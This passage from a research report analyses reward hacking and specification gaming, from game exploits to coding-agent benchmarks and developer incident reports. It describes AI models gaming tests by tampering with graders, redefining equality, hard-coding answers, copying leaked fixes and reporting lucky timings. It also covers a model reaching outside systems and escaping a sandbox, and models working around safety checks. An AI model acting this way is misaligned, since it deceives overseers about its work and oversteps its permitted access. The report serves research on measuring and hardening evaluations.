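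Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that looked for useful rules of thumb, won a war-game competition two years running with fleets such as a very large number of stationary, defenceless ships. The case is novel if rival players almost never built similar fleets, but the entry doesn't describe what they built. In another entry, Eurisko searched for the concepts with the highest "worth" and added its own name as their author. Each altered record resembled a genuine credit, much like the teacher's altered grades in the previous section.

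In the list's only language model case, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) explain that the bug also reversed a penalty in a way that kept the text fluent as training made it obscene. The reversed reward was wrong for every sentence, including ordinary ones. Whether the case involved novel states depends on how often the model wrote obscene text before this training, which is unclear.

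### How far the result depends on the choices

The range of 39 to 65 per cent is wide, and it depends on choices about what to count and what to compare it with. The next table shows how the range would change under some other choices.

| Choice | Lowest novel share | Highest novel share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main coding | 39% | 65% |
| Count the four hide-and-seek tricks separately | 42% | 66% |
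| Add the nine newer entries | 37% | 68% |
| Leave out the 14 entries credited to Lehman and colleagues | 35% | 60% |
| Reverse three doubtful verdicts, in whichever direction matters | 34% | 69% |
| Treat a beginner's fumbling as ordinary behaviour | 39% | 56% |
| Compare the four reward-model cases with the models' training data | 39% | 71% |
| Leave out software faults | 19% | 49% |

The hide-and-seek entry combines four exploits from one project. Baker and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents, hiders and seekers, in a simulated playground. In early versions the playground had no boundary, and hiders sometimes grabbed a wall and ran away with it forever. Later, seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Hiders also learned to push ramps through the outer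 wall, and seekers learned to launch themselves into the air from ramps. All four exploits are novel, so counting them separately raises the share a little.

The nine newer entries make little difference, mostly because the rule is hard to apply to them. Two are novel: an optimiser that designed unrealistic molecules with good computed scores, and a summariser that wrote gibberish when its only reward was ROUGE, a standard automatic score for summaries. One is familiar: language models that agree too readily with their users. The other six are undecided. They include Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisting that 16 December 2022 was still in the future, and Meta's Galactica citing papers that didn't exist. A made-up citation looks like any other, but a competent scientist practically never writes one. It's also debatable whether some of these are specification gaming, since the stated objective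 is usually just to predict likely text.

Another coder could reasonably disagree about several verdicts. CycleGAN's map looks normal. The evolved logic circuit relied on a gate with no connection to the rest, but it distinguished between the tones it was supposed to. The robot with the disabled gripper hit a box in a way that forced the gripper open, which might conceivably happen by accident. Counting all three as familiar would lower the lowest figure to 34 per cent. If the boat race, the Lego block and the empty list were counted as novel instead, the highest would rise to 69 per cent.

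Changing the reference set has more varied effects. If ordinary behaviour also included the trial and error of a system that has only begun to learn, the five undecided cases would become familiar. At that stage, a robot arm already bumps into tables and moves in front of cameras, and simulated bodies clap, twitch and hop before they can walk. Most of the software faults would remain novel, because they need a sequence of events that random movement seldom produces.

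One entry describes how the state compared with a learned scorer's training data. Singh and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to recognise images in which an object had reached its target, then used its estimated probability of success as a robot's reward. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way and got a probability of 1.0 without moving the object to the target. The researchers explained that the classifier had not been trained on failures of that kind, so the case is novel on both standards. The descriptions of the four video-game cases don't show whether the reward models had trained on near misses, so all four would be undecided by the training-data standard.

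Software faults affect the result most. They account for 16 of the 24 novel cases, three of the undecided ones, and none of the familiar ones. Without those 19, only eight of the remaining 43 cases are definitely novel. This pattern is plausible because people who build or play a game run into its common faults and fix them, so the remaining faults tend to be in states that ordinary play seldom reaches. A scoring error in an ordinary state causes no visible malfunction, so it may go unnoticed through any number of normal runs.

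There is good reason to count these cases, even though a system working outside a simulator can't exploit a simulator's physics. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption about the system, rather than the bug itself. The designers often make the assumption without thinking about it, and the agent exploits the difference between what they assumed and how the system works. They point out that a program managing real traffic might find security holes in the routing software. But the proportion of software faults reflects where the examples come from, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* notes that most clear examples arise in toy environments. The few entries with physical hardware are more evenly split. The radio and the logic circuit are novel, while the Roomba and a small Lego robot are familiar. The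 Lego robot stayed on its track by reversing along a straight stretch instead of following the next curve.

Nobody appears to have published a version of the list that marks which cases involved new states. The closest thing is Krakovna's distinction between a reward with a faulty design, as in the boat race, and one with a faulty implementation, as in the Qbert bug. It fits the verdicts here fairly well, since no case involving a software fault was judged familiar, but it would miss the eight novel cases that don't involve one.

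Six cases on the public list are also on Dharna and colleagues' list, which separates flawed scoring from exploited environments. They put hide-and-seek, World Models and the evolved radio under exploited environments, and all three involved novel states. They put the boat race, the robot hand and CycleGAN under flawed scoring. The boat race involved a familiar state, CycleGAN involved a novel one, and the robot hand is undecided. In this tiny sample, an exploited environment seems to be a good sign of a novel state, but flawed scoring isn't a reliable sign of a familiar one.

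Two of their other anecdotes suggest that the share may also depend on how well a system explores. Both come from NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game in which the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom and bring it back. In a 2021 competition, many of the top-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters. Players routinely kill monsters there, so that exploit is familiar.

Klissarov and colleagues (2024) set a harder task, finding a character called the Oracle several levels down, and gave their agent an extra reward based on a language model's judgments of progress in the game. The agent was scored as succeeding 40 per cent of the time, an unprecedented rate, without ever leaving the first level. It hunted down, killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations in NetHack. Monsters then changed their appearance at every step, and when one next to the agent looked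 like the Oracle, the success checker counted the task as complete. A player really looking for the Oracle would almost never meet it that way, so this exploit is novel. Earlier algorithms hadn't found it, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored well enough to reach the game's rarer mechanics.

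## What do benchmarks of coding agents show about familiar and unfamiliar exploits?

Krakovna's list is mostly about games and simulators, and each entry records something that happened at least once. Benchmarks of coding agents measure how often gaming happens. A coding agent is a language model that can read and write files, run commands and see the results. A benchmark's designers leave a shortcut open, run agents on many tasks and count how many times the agents take it.

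Almost every program differs from all earlier ones, so this section applies the coding rule to kinds of files, commands and results rather than their exact contents.

Reading a file in the same folder as the task's inputs is familiar, since a competent programmer looks through the folder before starting. Hard-coding, which means writing expected answers into a program instead of computing them, is usually familiar too. Legitimate programs contain many constants and special cases, and *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) notes that precomputing frequent or difficult cases is a normal way to speed up a program.

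Editing a test can be familiar or novel. Correcting a wrong expected value is familiar, because programmers edit tests all the time. An edit that stops the test from checking anything is novel, as was GenProg's deletion of the answer file. It is unclear how to classify crashing the grader or making it time out, because ordinary code also crashes and runs too long but seldom scores higher as a result.

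### Shortcuts in the working folder

Among benchmarks of coding agents, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives the most useful breakdown. It tests 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, all released in 2024 or 2025, on four families of tasks: data pipelines, log analysis, speeding up code and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. The models did the steps in each family separately or in chains, where later steps needed the output of earlier ones. Their instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. A grader that the models couldn't access recomputed the right answers. The benchmark separately used fixed rules to search the record of commands and file changes for shortcuts, so a run could be correct and still count as an exploit.

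In one task, the agent gets a 50-megabyte service log and has to list the requests that match a time window and certain error codes. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls (commands or scripts the model runs). OpenAI's o3 listed the folder and found a metadata directory that the task description hadn't mentioned. A file there contained the answers prepared for the grader. The model copied them and finished in two calls.

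This case is familiar under the rule, because an analyst who finds an index next to a huge log will probably open it. But it is novel compared with the runs the benchmark counts as honest. None of those runs can include reading that directory, because the monitor treats any such reading as an exploit.

Another task asks for a five-step machine-learning pipeline. The visible checker confirmed that a report contained three performance figures and that a model file existed, but it never loaded the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up plausible figures and left an empty model file. This exploit also counts as familiar, though with some doubt, because passing depended on the presence of a file and three numbers, which every honest run produces. Leaving the file empty did not help it pass, much as the fires did not add to the racing boat's score.

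Thaman sorts exploits into six categories. The verdicts in the last column apply the coding rule to them.

| Category | What the agent does | Share of exploits | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence manipulation | Skips required steps and fakes their output | 31% | Familiar |
| Leakage | Takes answers from files next to the task | 24% | Familiar |
| Tampering | Changes the code or settings that measure the result | 19% | Novel |
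| Proxy gaming | Satisfies a shallow format check or a stand-in measure | Part of the remaining 26% | Familiar |
| Special-casing | Fits the program to the visible tests | Part of the remaining 26% | Familiar |
| Denial of evaluation | Makes the grader crash or time out | Part of the remaining 26% | Undecided |

The familiar share is therefore between 55 and 81 per cent, depending on how much of the last 26 per cent was denial of evaluation. It is probably nearer the top of that range, because denial attempts earned no credit in this benchmark and aren't among the dominant categories for any of the 13 models.

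This estimate depends heavily on two of the verdicts. Leaving faked output undecided, as the previous section did with Galactica's invented citations, would lower the minimum to 24 per cent. Counting every edit to a checker as ordinary programming would raise the maximum to 100 per cent, but that is hard to defend for the example of tampering that Thaman reconstructs from recurring patterns. In that example, an agent told to make some matrix code four times faster cuts the number of timing runs from ten to two and adds 50 milliseconds to the baseline's time. The measured speed-up is then 5.1 times, nearly all of it due to those changes.

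When a run fits several categories, Thaman's order of precedence puts tampering first, so the novel share may look larger than it would if every shortcut were counted separately.

### More exploits, and a different mixture

Exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is with R1-Zero's sibling DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but took shortcuts in only 0.6 per cent of runs. V3's later training relied mainly on examples to imitate, whereas R1-Zero's was reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. In all four families of work, V3 stayed below 1 per cent and R1-Zero above 12. Because all of the later training differed, Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association, not as a clean test of reinforcement learning.

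The models also differed in the kinds of exploit they used. Leakage was the main category for V3 and the other models with exploit rates between 0 and 1 per cent. R1-Zero mostly manipulated sequences and tampered, and tampering was the main category for o3, which had the second-highest rate. Models that exploit more often may therefore also use a larger proportion of novel exploits. The evidence is weak because V3's rate was only 0.6 per cent, so a handful of exploits determined its main category.

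Models used existing exploits more often when honest solutions took more work. Thaman made tasks harder, for instance with more data and tighter time limits, but kept the available exploits the same. Successful honest runs then took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent for R1-Zero and from 0 to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the smallest rises could be chance.

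In 72 per cent of exploits by models that show their reasoning, the model gave an explicit rationale, typically that the shortcut was efficient or practical.

Thaman also tested four repairs, known as hardening. Together they cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the proportion of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent.

| Repair | Fall in exploit rate when used alone |
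| --- | --- |
| Run the grader outside the agent's workspace, protect its files and reject malformed output | 41.5% |
| Remove files the task doesn't need | 36.9% |
| Check that each step really happened | 32.3% |
| Randomise file names and other intermediate details | 20.0% |

In terms of the opening section's formula, removing files limits the states the policy can reach, while checking each step narrows the gap between proxy and true reward. With step checks, the agent can still fake a result, but the fake doesn't score well. Each repair removed about a third of the exploits, and neither required anyone to detect unusual behaviour. In the log task, o3 solved the problem honestly once the metadata directory was gone.

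### Programs that satisfy only the tests

Gabor and colleagues gave 154 hard programming-contest problems to three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent worked in a folder where it could edit the problem statement, a solution template, most of the test cases and the script that ran them. The researchers held back the remaining test cases, used language models as judges, and reviewed every suspicious run by hand.

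The reported percentages correspond to 14 clear reward hacks in 462 runs. Thirteen were hard-coded answers, which are familiar. In the other, Gemini removed the time limit from the testing script, but the program it submitted was correct and also worked with the original script. The familiar share is 93 per cent if that edit counts as novel, and 100 per cent if it doesn't count as gaming.

Nine of the 13 hard-coded solutions came from nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. In one of these problems, any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions is a correct answer. For one input, any positive integer followed by 1 is correct, but the test accepts only 20250126 followed by 1. A program that doesn't hard-code the answer has almost no chance of producing that pair. On the other 145 problems, the three agents hard-coded answers only four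 times in 435 runs.

The researchers put 34 "heuristic solutions" in a separate category of misaligned behaviour. These programs have some real structure but don't solve the problem in general. One by Claude Code searched every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for large ones, where 0 was often right. Such programs are familiar, since a contestant running out of time might submit the same thing. Counting all of them would raise the familiar share to at least 98 per cent. But 24 of the 30 that Claude Code wrote for the ordinary problems failed the visible tests too, so they hadn't satisfied even the literal objective. (Three passed every test, including the hidden ones.)

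Gemini also deleted the testing files five times after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. The deletions didn't affect the score, so they aren't novel exploits.

Larger programs offer more room to pass tests without meeting the specification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 tasks ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them as a user would. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the two sets of tests.

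Its most striking result is a C compiler written by Codex. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run. Codex instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Codex's compiler looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

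An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent selected the table because it scored higher. This is the hardest case of hard-coding to classify as familiar, and it is best left undecided. Lookup tables are very common in software, but a competent compiler writer almost never delivers one in place of a compiler.

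Deliberate exploits like this were rare, and features that failed in combination were much more common. On the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query operation. One such program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had added. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate, but it fits the definition of specification gaming because the program passed the visible tests without being a working database.

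These failures are familiar by the rule, because both the code and the tests it passed are ordinary. The unfamiliar inputs come afterwards, such as a query that joins two tables and groups the result. The visible tests contain nothing like it, although a database user might write one on the first day. In the first picture from the opening section, the optimiser gets an inflated score by moving into unfamiliar states. Here the inflated score comes from the tested inputs, and the damage appears on untested ones.

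A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision has the same weakness. It passed an established suite of more than 900 C programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8 per cent of the visible compiler tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. Most of the failures came from accepting programs it should have rejected, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The suite used in its development contained only valid programs, so invalid ones were new relative to that suite, though programmers write them every day.

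A misleading score explains only part of the gap in SpecBench. When Zhao and colleagues added combined-feature tests to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, so the agents could have done better but had lacked a reason to. On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points. The largest gaps also grew with program size, by roughly 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Some of these agents were probably just failing at a hard task, and a difference in pass rates can't distinguish that from gaming.

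In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) put the shortcut in the data instead of the tests. Seven agents had to improve a model's predictions on a public test set. In one task, records from the same source, such as a single customer, appeared in both the training and test data, so an agent could look up a customer's past results instead of learning a general pattern. In another, the test data contained near-copies of training records. In the last, the labels were random, so any lasting improvement on the public score had to come from fitting those particular labels.

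The language-model judges classed 57.1 per cent of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 per cent on the shared-customer task, 72.5 per cent on the near-copies and 16.3 per cent on the coin flips. An instruction to avoid such shortcuts lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 points. All three exploits are familiar. For example, averaging a customer's past results is a standard technique that works well when the same customers will come back, but it counts as gaming here because the hidden test used new customers.

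### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Some benchmarks make honest success impossible, so an agent that passes must have cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini's *ImpossibleBench* (2025) takes problems from two existing benchmarks and introduces a direct conflict between the tests and the specification. In a simple example from Reiter's *do llms cheat on benchmarks* (2025), one test requires a function to return 4 for the input 2, and another requires it to return 5 for the same input.

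OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, when a test's expected answer was altered to be slightly wrong. It cheated on 2.9 per cent of similarly altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. Stronger models generally cheated more.

No honest attempt can pass all the tests here, so the coding rule counts every success as a novel state, and a detector would only need to flag any full pass. This result is not evidence about tasks with honest solutions, where a pass is the normal outcome.

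Judging the methods is more useful. Some agents edited the tests. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of these edits corrected a faulty test, which would arguably be desirable if the instructions hadn't forbidden it. Such edits are familiar. Other agents redefined equality so that a comparison with the expected answer always returned true. This is novel, because a good-faith solution has no use for an answer that equals everything. A third method was to keep a record of earlier events. In Reiter's example, a function that counts its calls could return 4 the first time and 5 the second. Many legitimate programs keep a count, but a competent answer to a simple arithmetic problem wouldn't, so it is unclear whether this method is novel.

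The overall cheating rates don't reveal how often agents used each method, and they can't be turned into a familiar share.

### Gaming that shows only in averages

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five of which involve no coding.

| Setting | What counts as gaming | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
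| Customer service | Leaving out the link for rating the service more often when the customer is hostile | Familiar |
| Email assistant | Hiding a message that recommends a rival assistant | Familiar |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale | Familiar |
| Multiple choice, known scoring | Picking a wrong answer that the grader is said to reward | Familiar |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a misaligned action that earns a high reward | Familiar |
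| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing | Familiar |
| Contest problems, easy | Passing a set of tests that includes a wrong one | Undecided |
| Contest problems, hard | Passing a set of tests that includes a wrong one | Undecided |

In the customer-service setting, no single conversation can reveal the gaming. The model is told to end each conversation with a link through which the customer can rate it, and one missing link could be an oversight. The researchers therefore compare how often the model omits the link for hostile and for friendly customers, and count only the difference. They treat the email assistant the same way, using a message about replacing a different product as the comparison. Both settings are especially clear examples of ordinary states that count as gaming only because of how often they occur.

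The data-entry setting resembles the faked pipeline report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found an empty file where an article should have been, read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and wrote a summary of the nonexistent article. The same doubt applies here, because the output has an ordinary form but a careful worker would have reported the missing article.

Every frontier model in the main comparison gamed at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In each pair, the later model's gaming rate was 32 to 170 per cent higher. Averaged over the settings, the rise was 301 per cent for coding and 43 per cent for everything else. The later models' greater skill may explain part of the increase,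 since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat.

Six of the eight settings are familiar, but that 75 per cent is a share of the settings the researchers designed, not of what the agents did. The researchers also preferred exploits that need little skill, so that they could compare weaker models with stronger ones, and they acknowledge that this may miss more complex hacks. Exploits that depend on a rarely visited state will often be among those complex hacks.

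### What can be estimated

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of category counts. It combines 11 public datasets, including TRACE, a collection of coding-agent transcripts, into 92,761 rows with common labels. Its main test used 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets.

Of these, 45 per cent are gaming of output style, which is familiar. An example is adding superlatives to a recommendation letter because the score counts positive words. Another 39 per cent are evaluation gaming, which combines hard-coding and copied answers with changes to tests, so it cannot be classed as a whole as either familiar or novel. Deception, at 8 per cent, is also mixed. One example is an agent that reads the solution to a word puzzle from a file and then invents a plausible series of guesses. Reward tampering and environment exploitation, which disable a check or interfere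 with the machinery that runs it, make up between 7 and 8 per cent and are novel. The familiar share is therefore between 45 and 92 per cent.

About half of the 5,021 transcripts show honest behaviour. The researchers included these for comparison and sorted them into the same categories, so each category's share of the transcripts only approximates its share of hacks. The shares also depend on how the researchers selected transcripts. All the reward-tampering cases come from one dataset, from which the researchers drew equal numbers of hacking and honest transcripts.

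The next table gives the benchmarks for which a familiar share can be worked out. None of their designers calculated one.

| Benchmark | What is counted | Familiar share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thaman | Exploits by 13 models in multi-step tasks | 55–81% |
| Gabor and colleagues | 14 clear reward hacks by three agents | 93–100% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Runs judged to be reward hacking, seven agents | 100% |
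| Quan and colleagues | 5,021 transcripts, about half of them honest | 45–92% |

SpecBench would probably have a high share of familiar exploits too, since deliberate exploits were rare and most of the other failures involved ordinary code. The rows count different things, so they shouldn't be averaged. But in three of the four, familiar exploits are the majority even at the low end of the range, whereas their share of the public list in the previous section was between 35 and 61 per cent. One likely reason for the difference is that the benchmarks don't include physics simulators, whose faults produced many of the list's novel cases.

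Designers also planted many of the shortcuts. BAITBENCH's share is 100 per cent because its designers chose three familiar exploits. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a simulated file system to a set of text games, hid four kinds of shortcut in it, and measured how often 12 models used each at least once in three consecutive games. The average was 34.8 per cent for a bug in the game's code, 17.5 per cent for reading the opponent's instructions, 12.7 per cent for a hidden file with the solution and 3.8 per cent for editing the opponent's instructions. They had put the hidden file in 13 games and the bug in five. Swapping those numbers would have changed the mix of exploits even with the same models.

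Thaman reports adding no deliberate weaknesses and says the unhardened version copies common practice, in which graders and their files often share a workspace with the agent. That makes its range of 55 to 81 per cent the most informative of these. But the monitor detects only the shortcuts that its rules describe. Thaman manually checked 50 runs that the monitor had passed as clean and found no exploits, but warns that the rules may miss new strategies. Any missed exploits would be absent from the count, and they would be more likely than most to involve an unfamiliar state, because nobody had thought to write a rule for them.

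## What was new in the cases that AI developers and evaluators reported?

Developers and outside evaluators also find gaming they didn't set out to study, usually while training a model or measuring what it can do. They often call these cases novel, sophisticated or deliberate, which can mean three different things: the state was novel under the coding rule, the exploit type was new, or the model acted deliberately, showing signs that it knew the user wanted something else.

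### Two hacks that Anthropic called novel

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026), which describes how Anthropic tested it, reports "two novel reward hacks" in a set of automated research tasks that earlier Claude models had also attempted.

In the first task, Mythos Preview had to speed up the training of a language model, and a clock measured one function call. Mythos Preview found another function that ran outside the timed call and moved all the relevant computation there, so the timed call only had to look up the result. In the second task, it had to forecast a time series. It found the test set that the grader used and trained its forecasting model on that set.

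Anthropic claims that nobody had observed these hacks before in these evaluations, so it is comparing the type of exploit with those seen in earlier models' runs on the same tasks. Training on test data is one of the oldest mistakes in machine learning, and people often make it by accident. Opening a data file within reach and fitting a model to it are both normal parts of forecasting, so this case is familiar under the coding rule, like o3's discovery of the answer file next to the service log.

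The timing case is harder to classify. Programs routinely prepare things before a timed section begins, so an honest solution probably also does some untimed work. The score already left out that work, and Mythos Preview moved much more work outside the timed section. That makes the case familiar, but a competent engineer would be unlikely to leave the timed call with nothing to do, so a stricter coder could leave the case undecided, as the previous section did with the compiler that looked up stored outputs.

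*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) described a test of a later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, on a programming task with known flaws. That model too did an unusual amount of work outside the metered function.

Anthropic lists another Mythos Preview incident as a shortcoming in research work, not as a reward hack. A user had asked the model to make a program run faster. After finishing its improvements, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try to get a faster timing by chance. It recorded a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds in its notes, but it logged an outlier of 7.473, roughly two standard deviations lower, as its new best.

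This is regressional Goodhart in an almost pure form. If the timings vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the chance that at least one of 160 falls two standard deviations below the average is

1 − 0.977¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.98.

The outlier was nearly certain to appear, although the code was no faster. Each timing was ordinary, and picking the best of many noisy measurements is a very old trick. But the model openly described what it was doing, writing in one note, "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". Of the three incidents, this one has the clearest evidence that the model acted deliberately and the weakest case for any other kind of novelty.

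### Answers found with ordinary tools

The largest count comes from Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports the company's 2026 audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real bugs that developers have since fixed. An auditing model reviewed each run without access to its pass or fail result. It classified 63 per cent of the successful runs as cases where Claude had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

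In 57 per cent of all runs, the agent found the merged change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 per cent, it found the fix in the project's version history, which came bundled with the task. These runs are familiar because developers use both sources all the time, and a competent one would check whether somebody had already fixed the bug.

These cases would look novel against a different reference set. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that an agent repairing real software couldn't look ahead to see how someone later fixed the problem. A benchmark of old bugs is meant to recreate the time before the fix existed, and compared with that time, a project history that already contains the fix is novel. The coding rule instead compares the agent with a competent person working in the agent's actual environment,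 who would find the same history and web pages.

Cursor then removed the version history and blocked the web, except for sites that supply software packages. The pass rate fell by 14 points, from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points (63 per cent of 87.1). If the new setup blocked all retrieval, the agent could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fixes.

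Anthropic reports a similar fraction for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. An improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions in multi-agent runs. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* raises the question of how often models hack tasks that they could solve in the normal way. In these two tests, the models could solve most of the tasks they hacked, which suggests that many of the shortcuts were convenient but not necessary.

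CAISI searched the logs of its own evaluations in 2025 and checked the successful cases by hand. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, GPT-5 solved three and o3 one by finding published solutions online. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the code it had to repair, and o4-mini passed five tasks by removing existing checks from the code or adding special cases for the tests. The first six cases are familiar. The other five probably are too, since developers also do both, though the individual changes might cast doubt on that.

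In another of CAISI's cases, GPT-4o reached a familiar state by an unusual method. It was supposed to make a test server unresponsive by exploiting a particular flaw, but it overwhelmed the server with random data instead. The grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding, which an honest solution would also have caused.

Failed attempts were much more common than successes. Five models edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini most often, and some of the edits made the tests skip whatever was failing. None of the edits worked, because the grader restored the original files before scoring. Without that step, some of them would have succeeded as novel exploits. The mix of successes therefore depends partly on which weaknesses the evaluator has already fixed.

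Developers can discover a case even if no step in it looks odd. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20 per cent over one weekend, which would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard. The company suspected a reward hack because scores on other benchmarks had not jumped in the same way, and then found the exploit.

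### States that honest work doesn't produce

METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, published several clear examples of novel states in 2025. One case in its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* involved a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The scorer computed the right answer, ran o3's kernel and compared the results. o3's code searched the running program for the scorer's answer and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a step needed to time the kernel correctly, so the kernel appeared to finish almost instantly.

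In a second case, o3 redefined equality so that every comparison with its output was true. In a third, it replaced the function that graded its programs with one that always reported success. All three cases are novel, because solving the task honestly does not involve interfering with the scorer.

METR could also compare the model with people. It had paid human experts to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and it knew of only one case of a person hacking a task the way the models did. No other report comes as close to measuring what ordinary behaviour includes. The comparison is imperfect because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

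Behaviour that is novel to people can be routine for a model. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks. The rate on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, was more than 43 times higher, or about 30 per cent. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run. The model's own runs on that task would be a poor reference set for judging novelty, as with the language models that looped on the boat-race grid.

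OpenAI found both kinds of state while training its models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints passages of model reasoning that OpenAI's Bowen Baker and colleagues published in 2025.

In one passage, the model plans to make a verification function always return true, and in another, it plans to read the expected value from the test's own variables. Both exploits are novel. In a third passage, the model notices that the tests only call the main function and check its return value, so the program can report success whenever its input is empty. This exploit is familiar, like the sorting program that returned an empty list, because programs often stop immediately when they have nothing to process.

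Claude Opus 4.6 produced a novel state on BrowseComp. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answers online and decoded them. Two attempts succeeded and 16 failed. BrowseComp requires searching the web, but a person looking for an obscure fact almost never ends up with a decoded copy of a test's answer key.

A few models went beyond the systems that their task involved. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes a security test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model being tested tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, so it didn't satisfy even the literal objective, but it involved a state that no honest attempt would produce.

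*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported in July that two OpenAI models had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. This is the clearest candidate for a novel state in any of these reports, because no competent attempt at a test involves another company's systems.

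Monitoring figures suggest that such behaviour is rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with those checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. The model always did this to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw the model use a flaw in its closed environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rates that incident as low in severity.

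Among the runs that have been counted, familiar states are far more common than novel ones. Cursor's 57 per cent alone represents more than 400 runs, and at least six of the 11 successes that CAISI counted on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified involved familiar states. About half of the cases described at length involved novel states, but writers choose those cases because they are striking.

### Deliberate hacks in familiar states

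The next table shows the three claims separately for seven of these cases. An exploit type counts as old if people or earlier programs had already used the same basic trick.

| Case | State | Exploit type | Signs of deliberateness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview moves work outside the timed call | Familiar | New to Anthropic's tests | None reported |
| Mythos Preview trains on the test set | Familiar | New to Anthropic's tests, old elsewhere | None reported |
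| Mythos Preview repeats runs for a lucky timing | Familiar | Old | Its notes call the result lucky |
| Opus 4.8 looks up published fixes | Familiar | Old | Some runs inferred that a fix existed |
| o3 takes the scorer's answer | Novel | Shared with another system | It said the plan didn't fit the user's intention |
| o3 replaces the grading function | Novel | Old | It described the trick in its output |
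| Opus 4.6 decodes BrowseComp's answers | Novel | Possibly new | It worked out which test it was taking |

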